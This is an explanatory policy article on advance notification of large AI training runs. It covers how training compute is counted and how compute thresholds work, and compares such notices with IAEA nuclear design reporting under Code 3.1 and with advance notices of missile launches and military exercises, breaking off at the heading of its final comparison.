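# Advance notification and reporting of large AI training runs

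## What it means to declare a training run

Advance notification rules require developers to tell a public authority before they start training a very large AI model. Reporting is a broader term that also covers statements developers make during or after the run. Any such formal statement is a declaration. The United States adopted a reporting rule in 2023 and revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has included a duty to notify since 2024, and some draft treaties would have states declare runs to one another or to an international body. Nearly all of these rules apply only to runs above a certain size.

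### Inside a training run

Current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with more text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large model is trained on trillions of them.

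Developers train a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, which gives the model general knowledge from a broad mass of data. It lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science. In post-training, the developer refines the resulting model, for instance by training it on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Laws differ on which of these stages count as part of one run, and this can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

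Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it performs. Each operation is one elementary step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of chips, the length of the run and its cost don't compare well across years, because newer chips do more work and prices fall. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is more like the car's speed. "Compute" is the everyday word for the total, and a compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The largest runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

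### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain where its formula comes from. To make a prediction, the network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, in effect one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

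C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Such a run is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the former American threshold of 10²⁶. It is close to a real case, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For that model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation that includes the extra work long texts require, a gap of about 6 per cent. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, P should include only the active parameters.

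The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, U the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and L the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, a cluster of that size performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would need about 64 days to reach the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the worked example.

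One method uses parameter and token counts, which are often trade secrets, while the other uses the number of busy chips and how long they ran, which whoever runs the data centre also knows roughly. The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models for which both were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that puts the maximum at about two. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for AI providers, accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. Errors of this size matter less because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and the worked example would still fall between the European and American thresholds if it were doubled or halved.

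### What a developer knows before the run

Developers can give notice before training because every term in both formulas is something they decide or book in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows the rough parameter count and the amount of training data one to three months before training begins, and has committed the chips and settled the configuration by the final two weeks. The Commission's formula for the hardware method therefore allows expected values as well as achieved ones.

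Capability is harder to forecast. Developers can predict a model's average error in predicting text quite well, because it falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. But a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen, and it can't work that out from the average error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Early, smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

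Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may well be right, but that doesn't help a regulator much, because the answer to a sum is either right or wrong and an attack either works or fails. The *International AI Safety Report* still concluded in February 2026 that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. A developer filing a notice before training can therefore state the size of the run with some confidence, but can only forecast the finished model's abilities.

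### Four duties

People use "reporting" for at least four different legal duties. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model is subject to each in turn.

Under a duty of advance notification, the developer must tell the authority a training run's planned size and dates before starting it, but does not have to wait for a reply. This gives the authority advance warning of the run but no power to block it.

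A report filed after the run can give measured figures and include test results. The authority gets better information but loses the chance to prepare for the run itself. Some rules cover both cases. The European duty, for example, starts when a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Erben and colleagues propose reporting both before and after the run, with a first notice in the weeks before training, a fuller one when training is complete and another when the model is final.

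Registration applies to a finished model, whereas the first two duties apply to a training run. The developer enters the model in a registry, a list that an authority maintains, perhaps as a condition of selling it. If the duty begins only at release, the developer never has to list a run it abandons or a model it keeps for its own staff.

The strictest requirement is pre-approval, which means a run may not start until the authority consents or a waiting period has passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that requires pre-approval for some runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to be declared to the treaty's governing body and approved by it in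 advance, and that the body could pause the run later. Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, including the one in the worked example.

Proposals for international agreements often include pre-approval or outright limits on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight such proposals and finds that four name compute thresholds, all of which would prohibit training above a certain level. Existing domestic rules mostly require only notification.

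Declarations also differ in who reports to whom. Under domestic law, a developer reports to its own government. Sixteen companies made a similar voluntary promise at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where they agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, information too sensitive to publish. Under a treaty, a state would report to other states or to a common body, as states already do with some weapons and military exercises. A government can declare only the runs it knows about, so an international duty would in practice need a domestic one beneath it. A domestic duty can exist without an international one, but foreign governments then learn nothing from a company's confidential notice unless its own government passes it on.

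### Why ask before the run

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) makes the fullest case for early notice. Until recently, Belfield observes, governments first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it, so they reacted late and perhaps overreacted. With some warning, the people who test models for dangerous abilities can reserve staff and time for the week when training ends, and security agencies can help protect the data and the computing cluster from theft or sabotage during the run. A company that has put its expectations on record can also be asked later how they compare with the result.

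Belfield's remaining argument is that declarations would reassure governments that nobody is carrying out a secret or dangerous run in their territory. This seems weaker than the other arguments, because warning and preparation are useful even if only honest developers report. A lack of declarations is reassuring only if the authority would have noticed an undeclared run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures supplied by developers, with no independent technical means of checking whether the figures are accurate or whether every relevant run has been disclosed.

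On the burden of reporting, Belfield points out that a company about to spend heavily on a run already has nearly all of this information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out runs at the frontier, and each does so once or twice a year. However, more runs will cross a fixed threshold as the frontier moves past it. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, identifies xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025 as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

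### How closely compute follows capability

The main doubt is whether FLOP are a good enough stand-in for what a model can do. In data that Erben and colleagues reproduce on 231 language models, larger runs reached lower prediction error. Compute also gives some guide to average scores over many tests, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task.

The link between training compute and capability has also weakened as developers have put more effort into post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI finds that its index of the best models' capabilities has risen by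 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, which takes extra compute at the time of use. The index doesn't separate the gains due to that compute from those due to training, but existing thresholds don't count compute at the time of use at all, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out.

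Steadily improving methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of roughly two to six a year according to the *International AI Safety Report*. At a factor of three, a capability that needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ a year later, well below the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models, while growing budgets push many unremarkable ones above it.

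Whether to raise or lower the threshold in response depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want regulators to watch the ten or twenty most advanced models, so they would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and keep adjusting it. The Commission could still bring smaller, dangerous models under the law by designating them based on their capabilities. MIRI wants to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level, but admits that nobody knows how many FLOP that would take, so it sets its limit below the compute used for most of today's leading models. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such a limit works only if advanced models still need large clusters that someone monitors and models trained below the limit remain harmless. The second condition is harder to meet in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with large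 language models, and a tool of similar size could be misused.

These failings count for more against a ban or a licence than against a duty to notify, because an unnecessary notice only means some extra paperwork for a company, while an unnecessary ban means it can't build the model. A model that no threshold catches is a problem under any of these rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute may work best as a cheap first filter for picking out developers who deserve a closer look, and the article from the Institute for Law & AI takes much the same view.

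There are few alternatives to a compute threshold for requiring notice before a training run. Capability tests need a trained model. The one obvious alternative is a spending threshold, since a developer has a budget before it has a model. Erben and colleagues consider this feasible, but they note that there is no agreement on whether to count salaries and preliminary experiments. Like a compute threshold, a dollar threshold would also need adjusting, because the price of a FLOP keeps falling.

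## Nuclear plant designs reported before construction, from 1976

Governments have had to report new nuclear plants in advance for about half a century, and for much of that time they have disagreed about how far in advance. They report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes.

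These countries accept the checks under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model that the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, approved in 1971. The model requires only that a state provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". The actual deadline is in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, a more detailed document.

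Iran's subsidiary arrangements, in force from 1976, used the standard text of the time. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to its Board, design information was due no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. In practice, states sent it 30 to 180 days before.

The deadline depended on when nuclear material arrived because the drafters of the model agreement saw getting that material as the main obstacle to making a bomb. Six months also seemed long enough to check the plans and decide how to monitor the plant. But the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a 2010 history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, explains that a state could finish an entire plant in secret and still comply, provided it had not yet brought in any uranium. The deadline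 had no calendar date until the state decided when to bring uranium in.

### Why Iraq changed the deadline

After the Gulf War of 1991, a Security Council resolution gave IAEA inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement does, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the hidden plants were already processing uranium, and Iraq should have reported these under any version of the rules. Others, such as the enrichment plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat, were well advanced but held no uranium yet. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb material needs much more of it than reactor fuel does. Iraq had no firm obligation to tell the IAEA about the plants without uranium until 180 days before uranium arrived.

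The late deadline also caused problems at plants that states intended to declare. By the time states gave notice, builders had often covered the details that inspectors most needed to see.

An earlier deadline would probably not have made Iraq more honest, since Iraq was also hiding plants it already had a duty to report. But if a state must report a plant when it decides to build it, an undeclared construction site is already a breach when someone finds it, and the state can't reply that it planned to report the plant later. When the IAEA's staff proposed the earlier deadline in November 1991, one of their stated aims was to remove any ambiguity about whether a state meant to place a new plant under safeguards.

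Most of the recognised nuclear-weapon states, which had little to lose at home, supported the change. The countries that would have to file the reports were less keen. Germany doubted that anyone could tell at the earliest stage of a project which information would matter. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes help with a design and would have to consent to sharing it. India and Zaire thought the early details too trivial to justify the cost of collecting them. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested as a compromise that states send the information in stages.

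The Board endorsed a staged version in February 1992, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). The agency's model text, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), gives the resulting deadlines, which the table compares with the old rule.

| Point in the project | Code 3.1 before 1992 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build, or to authorise building, whichever is earlier | Nothing due | Preliminary design information, as soon as the state takes the decision |
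| Design work and construction | Nothing due | Further information as the design develops |
| 180 days before construction starts | Nothing due | Completed questionnaire based on the construction plans |
| 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | Completed questionnaire | Completed questionnaire based on the plant as built |

A decision to make significant changes to an existing plant also requires a notice. Under the model text, a state that can't complete a questionnaire on time may agree on a later date with the agency.

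The Board couldn't impose the new code, because each state's subsidiary arrangements are an agreement between that state and the IAEA. It could only call on states to amend them. By September 1993 the agency had written to 35 states and eight had agreed, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1993). Iran did not accept the new code until 2003.

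### From questionnaire to inspection

In a short first notice, the state identifies the plant and gives its general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. It also includes whatever it already knows about the layout of the main equipment and the path nuclear material will take through the plant. The completed questionnaire gives more detail, particularly on how the operator will measure and account for the material.

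Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. If a state considers part of a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises.

Inspectors then visit the site to compare the plant with the plans, during construction and again once it is running. They call this design information verification. One purpose, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), is to make sure that nobody builds a "diversion pathway" into the plant. An extra pipe that bypasses a measuring point would be one example, and it is much easier to spot before the concrete is poured. The right to check the design continues after the plant opens, and even after it closes.

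Early notice also gives the agency time to plan. According to the paper that the Board approved in 1992 (reprinted in the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*), a design is easiest to alter in the preliminary phase. At that point the designers can still leave room for cameras, put measuring points where the material will pass, and arrange doors and valves so that inspectors can seal them. If a new type of plant needs new monitoring equipment, the agency has time to develop and fund it. The operator also avoids having to refit a finished plant. Whitlock (2024) describes a voluntary practice, "safeguards by design", in which talks about safeguards start before the formal notice is due.

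National law has to impose the duty on the companies that run the plants. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require an operator to tell the British nuclear regulator as soon as it decides to change a plant's purpose, type or capacity. The operator would then have to submit a questionnaire on the final design at least 200 days before the work starts. The extra 20 days presumably give the regulator time to pass the information on to the IAEA.

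### Iran accepts the code, then suspends it

In August 2002, news reports described a large underground site at Natanz in Iran. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about the site the next month and was able to visit in February 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants there. The smaller plant already had more than 100 of its roughly 1,000 planned centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The larger plant was to hold over 50,000.

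The agency's report that June listed several things Iran had failed to declare, including uranium it had imported in 1991. Building Natanz in secret was not on the list, presumably because the old Code 3.1 had still applied to Iran.

Iran accepted the modified code by letter on 26 February 2003, and at first the code produced the early notice its drafters wanted. In May, Iran told the agency that it planned to build a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium. Construction was not due to start until 2004.

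This lasted four years. On 24 March 2007 the Security Council passed another resolution demanding that Iran suspend enrichment. Five days later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions* (2007), Iran announced that it had "suspended" the modified code and would go back to the 1976 version. In April Iran objected to inspectors checking the design of the Arak reactor, because the reactor was far from ready to receive nuclear material. After that, the agency could follow construction only by satellite.

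In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, and Western governments revealed the plant publicly the same month. The IAEA (2009) reported that Iran submitted a preliminary questionnaire on 18 October and that inspectors first checked the design on 26 and 27 October. The plant was at an advanced stage of construction and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

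Iran planned to start up the plant in 2011, at least 15 months after the notice. That met the 1976 rule, which required six months' notice. Under the modified code, the notice was late by however long Iran had already been building the plant.

### The legal dispute

Iran's first argument was that its parliament had never ratified the change it accepted in 2003. The IAEA replied that, under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side can change agreed subsidiary arrangements alone, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. The agency's model text also allows the two sides to amend subsidiary arrangements by an exchange of notes, and it does not mention a parliamentary vote. The ratification argument therefore looks weak, particularly as Iran had applied the code for four years without ratification.

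A more basic objection is that subsidiary arrangements may not be legally binding. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises an exchange between James Acton, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, and the lawyer Dan Joyner. Acton treats the arrangements as contracts between the agency and the state, while Joyner thinks they may have no legal force. In 2011 an Iranian official called the modified code "merely a suggestion", according to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*.

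In March 2009, six months before the Qom disclosure, the IAEA's Legal Adviser said that Iran's refusal to apply the modified code was inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements, but that it was hard to call a return to the old rule a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement says only "as early as possible", and the agency had accepted the 180-day rule as meeting that standard for some 22 years. More than 60 states with little nuclear activity were also not yet bound by the newer rule. On Arak, the adviser said that refusing inspectors access was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement, because Code 3.1 sets the date by which a state must submit a design and does not affect when inspectors may check it.

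Just after the Qom plant came to light, Acton argued in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2009) that Iran was in breach no matter when it began construction. If construction started before March 2007, as the United States claimed, the modified code undisputedly applied. If it started later, the code still applied, because Iran had no power to suspend it. The IAEA took the same view of the code, and Elbaradei told the Board in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei* that Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it.

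The Board then urged Iran to apply the modified code, stop construction at Qom and explain when it had designed and built the plant. RIA Novosti's *UN nuclear watchdog suspects Iran of hiding information* (2009) quotes the agency's warning that the late declaration made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants. That loss of confidence was a practical setback for Iran, regardless of who was right about Article 39.

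Syria never sent a notice for the building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, that Israel destroyed in September 2007. Syria said the building was a military site with no nuclear purpose. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor and that Syria should have declared it, and the Board reported Syria to the Security Council. Natanz, Qom and Dair Alzour all came to light through journalists or foreign governments rather than through Code 3.1. At Qom and Dair Alzour, though, the code gave the agency a clear standard to apply once it knew about the sites.

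### A declared plant that nobody has inspected

Iran agreed to apply the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the code in February 2021. In a statement carried by the state news agency IRNA (2024), Iran said the code was one of the deal's voluntary measures, which it could drop when the other side didn't keep its commitments. This doesn't answer the IAEA's argument that Iran had already been bound by the code for twelve years when it agreed to the deal.

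Iran did declare another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. In June of that year Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and in July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2026 inspectors had seen neither the Isfahan plant nor its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Without inspections, the agency has learned little from the declaration except that the plant exists.

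Iran blames the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that, according to Iran's foreign ministry, cooperation would not improve while the present situation lasted. Iran had earlier said that it built the Qom plant partly for protection against attack. A state that expects attacks on its declared sites has a motive to report late or leave out the location, whatever deadline it has accepted.

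### Reactors and training runs

A training run is over within months, much faster than a nuclear construction project. Iran gave notice of the Arak reactor in 2003, and six years later the reactor was still some years from completion. AI developers typically know even the rough size of a run only one to three months before it starts, so if notice were due 180 days before the start, they would often have nothing definite to report.

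A finished plant also provides physical evidence that a training run does not. Satellites could still observe the work at Arak after inspectors lost access. They can see a data centre too, but its exterior doesn't show what the chips are computing, and the same chips can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

The IAEA faced a similar problem at Al Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraq had declared three facilities there, and inspectors had routine access to agreed points inside them. Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing enrichment equipment in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had never visited. In a data centre, an undeclared training run could take place in the same hall as a declared one.

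Design checks work poorly for AI training runs. They work on a nuclear plant because the pipes and walls limit what the plant can do, and changing them takes time and leaves traces. A developer can extend a training run, or change the data halfway through, without altering the data center. A notice filed before a run therefore mostly describes what the developer intends to do, which strengthens the case for a second report when the run ends. The IAEA similarly asks for a new questionnaire on the plant as built.

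The staged format suits training runs well. Germany's complaint that early information is too sketchy to be useful also applies to a model that nobody has trained yet, and staged reporting can address it there too. The first notice would need only the equivalent of a plant's purpose, capacity and location, such as the planned compute, the data centre and the expected dates.

Drafters of such a rule also have to decide which document should contain the deadline. The IAEA's was in the subsidiary arrangements, so the Board could seek a change in 1992 without reopening the safeguards agreements. That placement also allowed Iran to argue that the new deadline had never bound it. Compute thresholds will need regular updating and may have to go in a document that is easy to amend. The event that triggers a notice should change much less often, so there is a good case for putting it in the main text.

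The choice of that event is the most useful part of Code 3.1 to copy. If notice is due a fixed time before training starts, the developer controls when it is due. It can reserve the chips, prepare the data and truthfully say that it has nothing to report yet, just as a state with an empty enrichment plant could before 1992. A duty to report that begins with the decision to train would prevent this.

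It is hard for outsiders to tell when a decision was made. The Board had to ask Iran for a chronology of the Qom plant, and the United States had its own view of when construction began. A company's decision to train a model may also emerge gradually from a series of experiments. A law could instead name a step that leaves a record, such as approving a budget or reserving a computing cluster. An authority could then ask for the document and compare its date with the date of the notice.

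## Notice of missile launches, military exercises and large explosions, from 1971

A missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, so if a country's radars pick up a rival's missile test, its leaders may have only minutes to decide whether they are under attack. Since 1971, rival states have agreed to tell each other about some lawful military activities in advance, so that nobody mistakes them for the start of a war.

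In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), describes the incident.

### What the agreements require

The United States and the Soviet Union made the first two agreements in the table, and Russia inherited them. The Hague Code of Conduct is a political commitment on ballistic missiles that more than 140 states have joined. The Vienna Document, also a political commitment, covers military exercises in the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States. New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The test-ban treaty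 of 1996 would outlaw all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

| Agreement | What triggers a notice | When it is due | Contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Planned missile launch beyond national territory, towards the other country | In advance, with no fixed period | Not specified | The other country |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | Planned date, launch area, impact area | The other country's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center |
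| Test-ban treaty, 1996 (voluntary) | Chemical explosion equal to 300 tonnes of TNT or more | In advance if possible | Place, time, amount and type of explosive, layout, purpose | The treaty organisation's technical secretariat |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | In advance, with no fixed period | General class of rocket, launch window, launch area, direction | All subscribing states |
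| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | At least 42 days before | Troop and equipment numbers, area, dates and purpose of each phase | All OSCE states |
| New START, 2011 to 2026 | Missile launches and changes to the weapons the treaty limited | Launches as in the 1988 agreement; many other changes within five days afterwards | Type, location and status of the weapon | The other country's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center |

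The 1971 agreement did not cover missiles that either country fired away from the other. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all long-range test launches, whatever their direction, but the Soviet Union refused to consider this separately from a full arms treaty. By 1988 the two sides had very similar wording on launch notices in their draft of START, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons. In mid-May the United States proposed signing that part separately, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). They signed it on 31 May, three years before START.

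The test-ban treaty provides for reporting chemical explosions because mines sometimes set off hundreds of tonnes of explosive at once, and such a blast can look like a small underground nuclear test on a seismometer. Mines usually belong to private companies, so Canada wrote a domestic notification requirement to accompany the treaty. The text published by Justice Canada would require anyone who carries out an explosion of 300 tonnes or more to notify a national authority, but this provision is not in force.

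### How well launch notices have worked

The 1988 agreement has outlasted START and New START. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since it took effect, although most of the compliance record is confidential. Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. The notice made American officers less likely to misread the launch, though it did not help Ukraine. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, has said that both countries still send notices, according to The Jerusalem Post.

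More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. It never opened, because the governments disagreed about missile defence and couldn't settle who would pay or who would be liable for accidents. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements about a specific worry tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

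Russia and China agreed in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. The agreement covers only missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km that one country fires roughly towards the other. The launching country must give notice at least 24 hours before the launch and again within 48 hours after it. Each country may skip the advance notice for two launches a year, which gives both militaries some room for secrecy. In 2020, the two countries extended the agreement for another ten years.

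India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 2005, but it has worked less well. Each side has complained that the other failed to announce launches. The agreement also doesn't cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace. India couldn't have given advance notice of an accident, but it didn't use its hotlines with Pakistan afterwards, and it took about 48 hours to acknowledge the launch.

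Russia started sending notices under the Hague Code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others weren't doing the same. The United States began in 2010 but promised notice of only "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2022) says launch notices have since become general practice. Outsiders can't easily check this, because subscribers keep the notices confidential, and the code has no mechanism for verifying them, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI points out.

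China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. China did notify several countries, reportedly including the United States, before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It has avoided a standing agreement with the United States, possibly because American intelligence would learn from regular notices when to watch.

### The end of New START

New START required far more reporting than the launch agreements. Each country had to tell the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a weapon covered by the treaty. In about a decade, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, several a day on average, and carried out over 300 inspections, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*.

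Russia stopped implementing the New START treaty on 28 February 2023. The United States retaliated in June by withholding some of its notices, including those on the locations of missiles and launchers, as Reuters reported in *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The United States kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to Inside Defense, and Russia said it was doing so too.

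The United States soon knew less about Russia's arsenal. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that, without Russian data and notices, it could no longer give total numbers for Russia's long-range nuclear forces. In a compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States could conclude only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly. Russia offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no formal agreement to keep those limits.

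The launch notices probably survived because they also benefit the sender. A country that tests a long-range missile wants its rival to know that the launch is not an attack. But its only reason to report that it has moved a launcher is to get similar reports in return.

### Staying under the exercise threshold

According to the OSCE, the rules on exercises grew out of a Cold War fear that one side would use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The first version, in 1975, called for 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. The Vienna Document later lowered the troop threshold and lengthened the notice period.

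It also sets stricter duties for larger exercises. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, a state must normally invite observers from all the other states. If it plans to use more than 40,000 troops, it must announce the exercise more than a year ahead and may hold only one of that size every three years.

The thresholds apply to forces that take part in the same exercise under a single operational command. A state can therefore run several exercises at once, give each its own name and commander, and count the troops separately. Before their joint exercise Zapad 2017, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have required observers. Western governments believed that the true figure was several times higher, counting the drills Russia was holding elsewhere at the same time. Russia denied that those drills were part of Zapad.

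Surprise exercises are another way around the rules. Armies sometimes test whether their troops can respond when they get no warning, which they couldn't do if the date were public. The Vienna Document therefore waives the 42 days' notice if the troops aren't told in advance. The state must still notify the others when the exercise begins, but it doesn't have to invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

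The exemption applies if the troops aren't told in advance, even if their generals have planned the exercise for months. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise test of about 150,000 troops, and the next day armed men seized the parliament in Crimea. The exercise drew attention to Ukraine's border while Russia took the peninsula, which is close to what the 1975 rule was meant to prevent.

OSCE states made a small improvement in 2012 by encouraging each other to give voluntary notice of their most significant exercises below the thresholds, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023). This did little to restrain Russia. In January 2022, Russia said its coming exercise in Belarus would stay within the Vienna limits, but some of the troops it sent there invaded Ukraine the following month.

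### Russia stops reporting

A state that suspects an unannounced exercise can ask for an explanation or an inspection. The host must answer an inspection request within 24 hours, but it can refuse further inspections once it has accepted three in a year.

In 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, the Ukrainian government asked Russia to explain. Russia replied that it had no obligation to do so, although it accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions. Early in 2022 it stopped hosting inspections, citing COVID-19. Other governments could already see the build-up in satellite images, so they didn't need Russia to notify them. The Vienna Document gave them the right to an explanation, and Russia's refusal to give one was a further warning.

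Russia then stopped sending the data on its forces that OSCE states exchange every December. Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that 50 of the 57 states filed for 2023 and another four filed late. The remaining three were Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and the last two hadn't filed for years.

In a letter explaining its decision, Russia said that the Czech Republic had stopped applying the document to Russia and that Ukraine was withholding data. It argued that any Russian report would reach both countries. It also accused 29 states of failing to send notices on time, which the United States denied in its own case. In June 2025, the Russian delegation to the OSCE (2025) was still asking whether other states expected it to respond to requests "unilaterally".

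Part of this argument is reasonable, because no army at war wants to send its enemy a list of its units. But Russia started the war, and it had already refused to explain its troop movements before the invasion, when other states most needed the Vienna Document to work.

### How training runs compare

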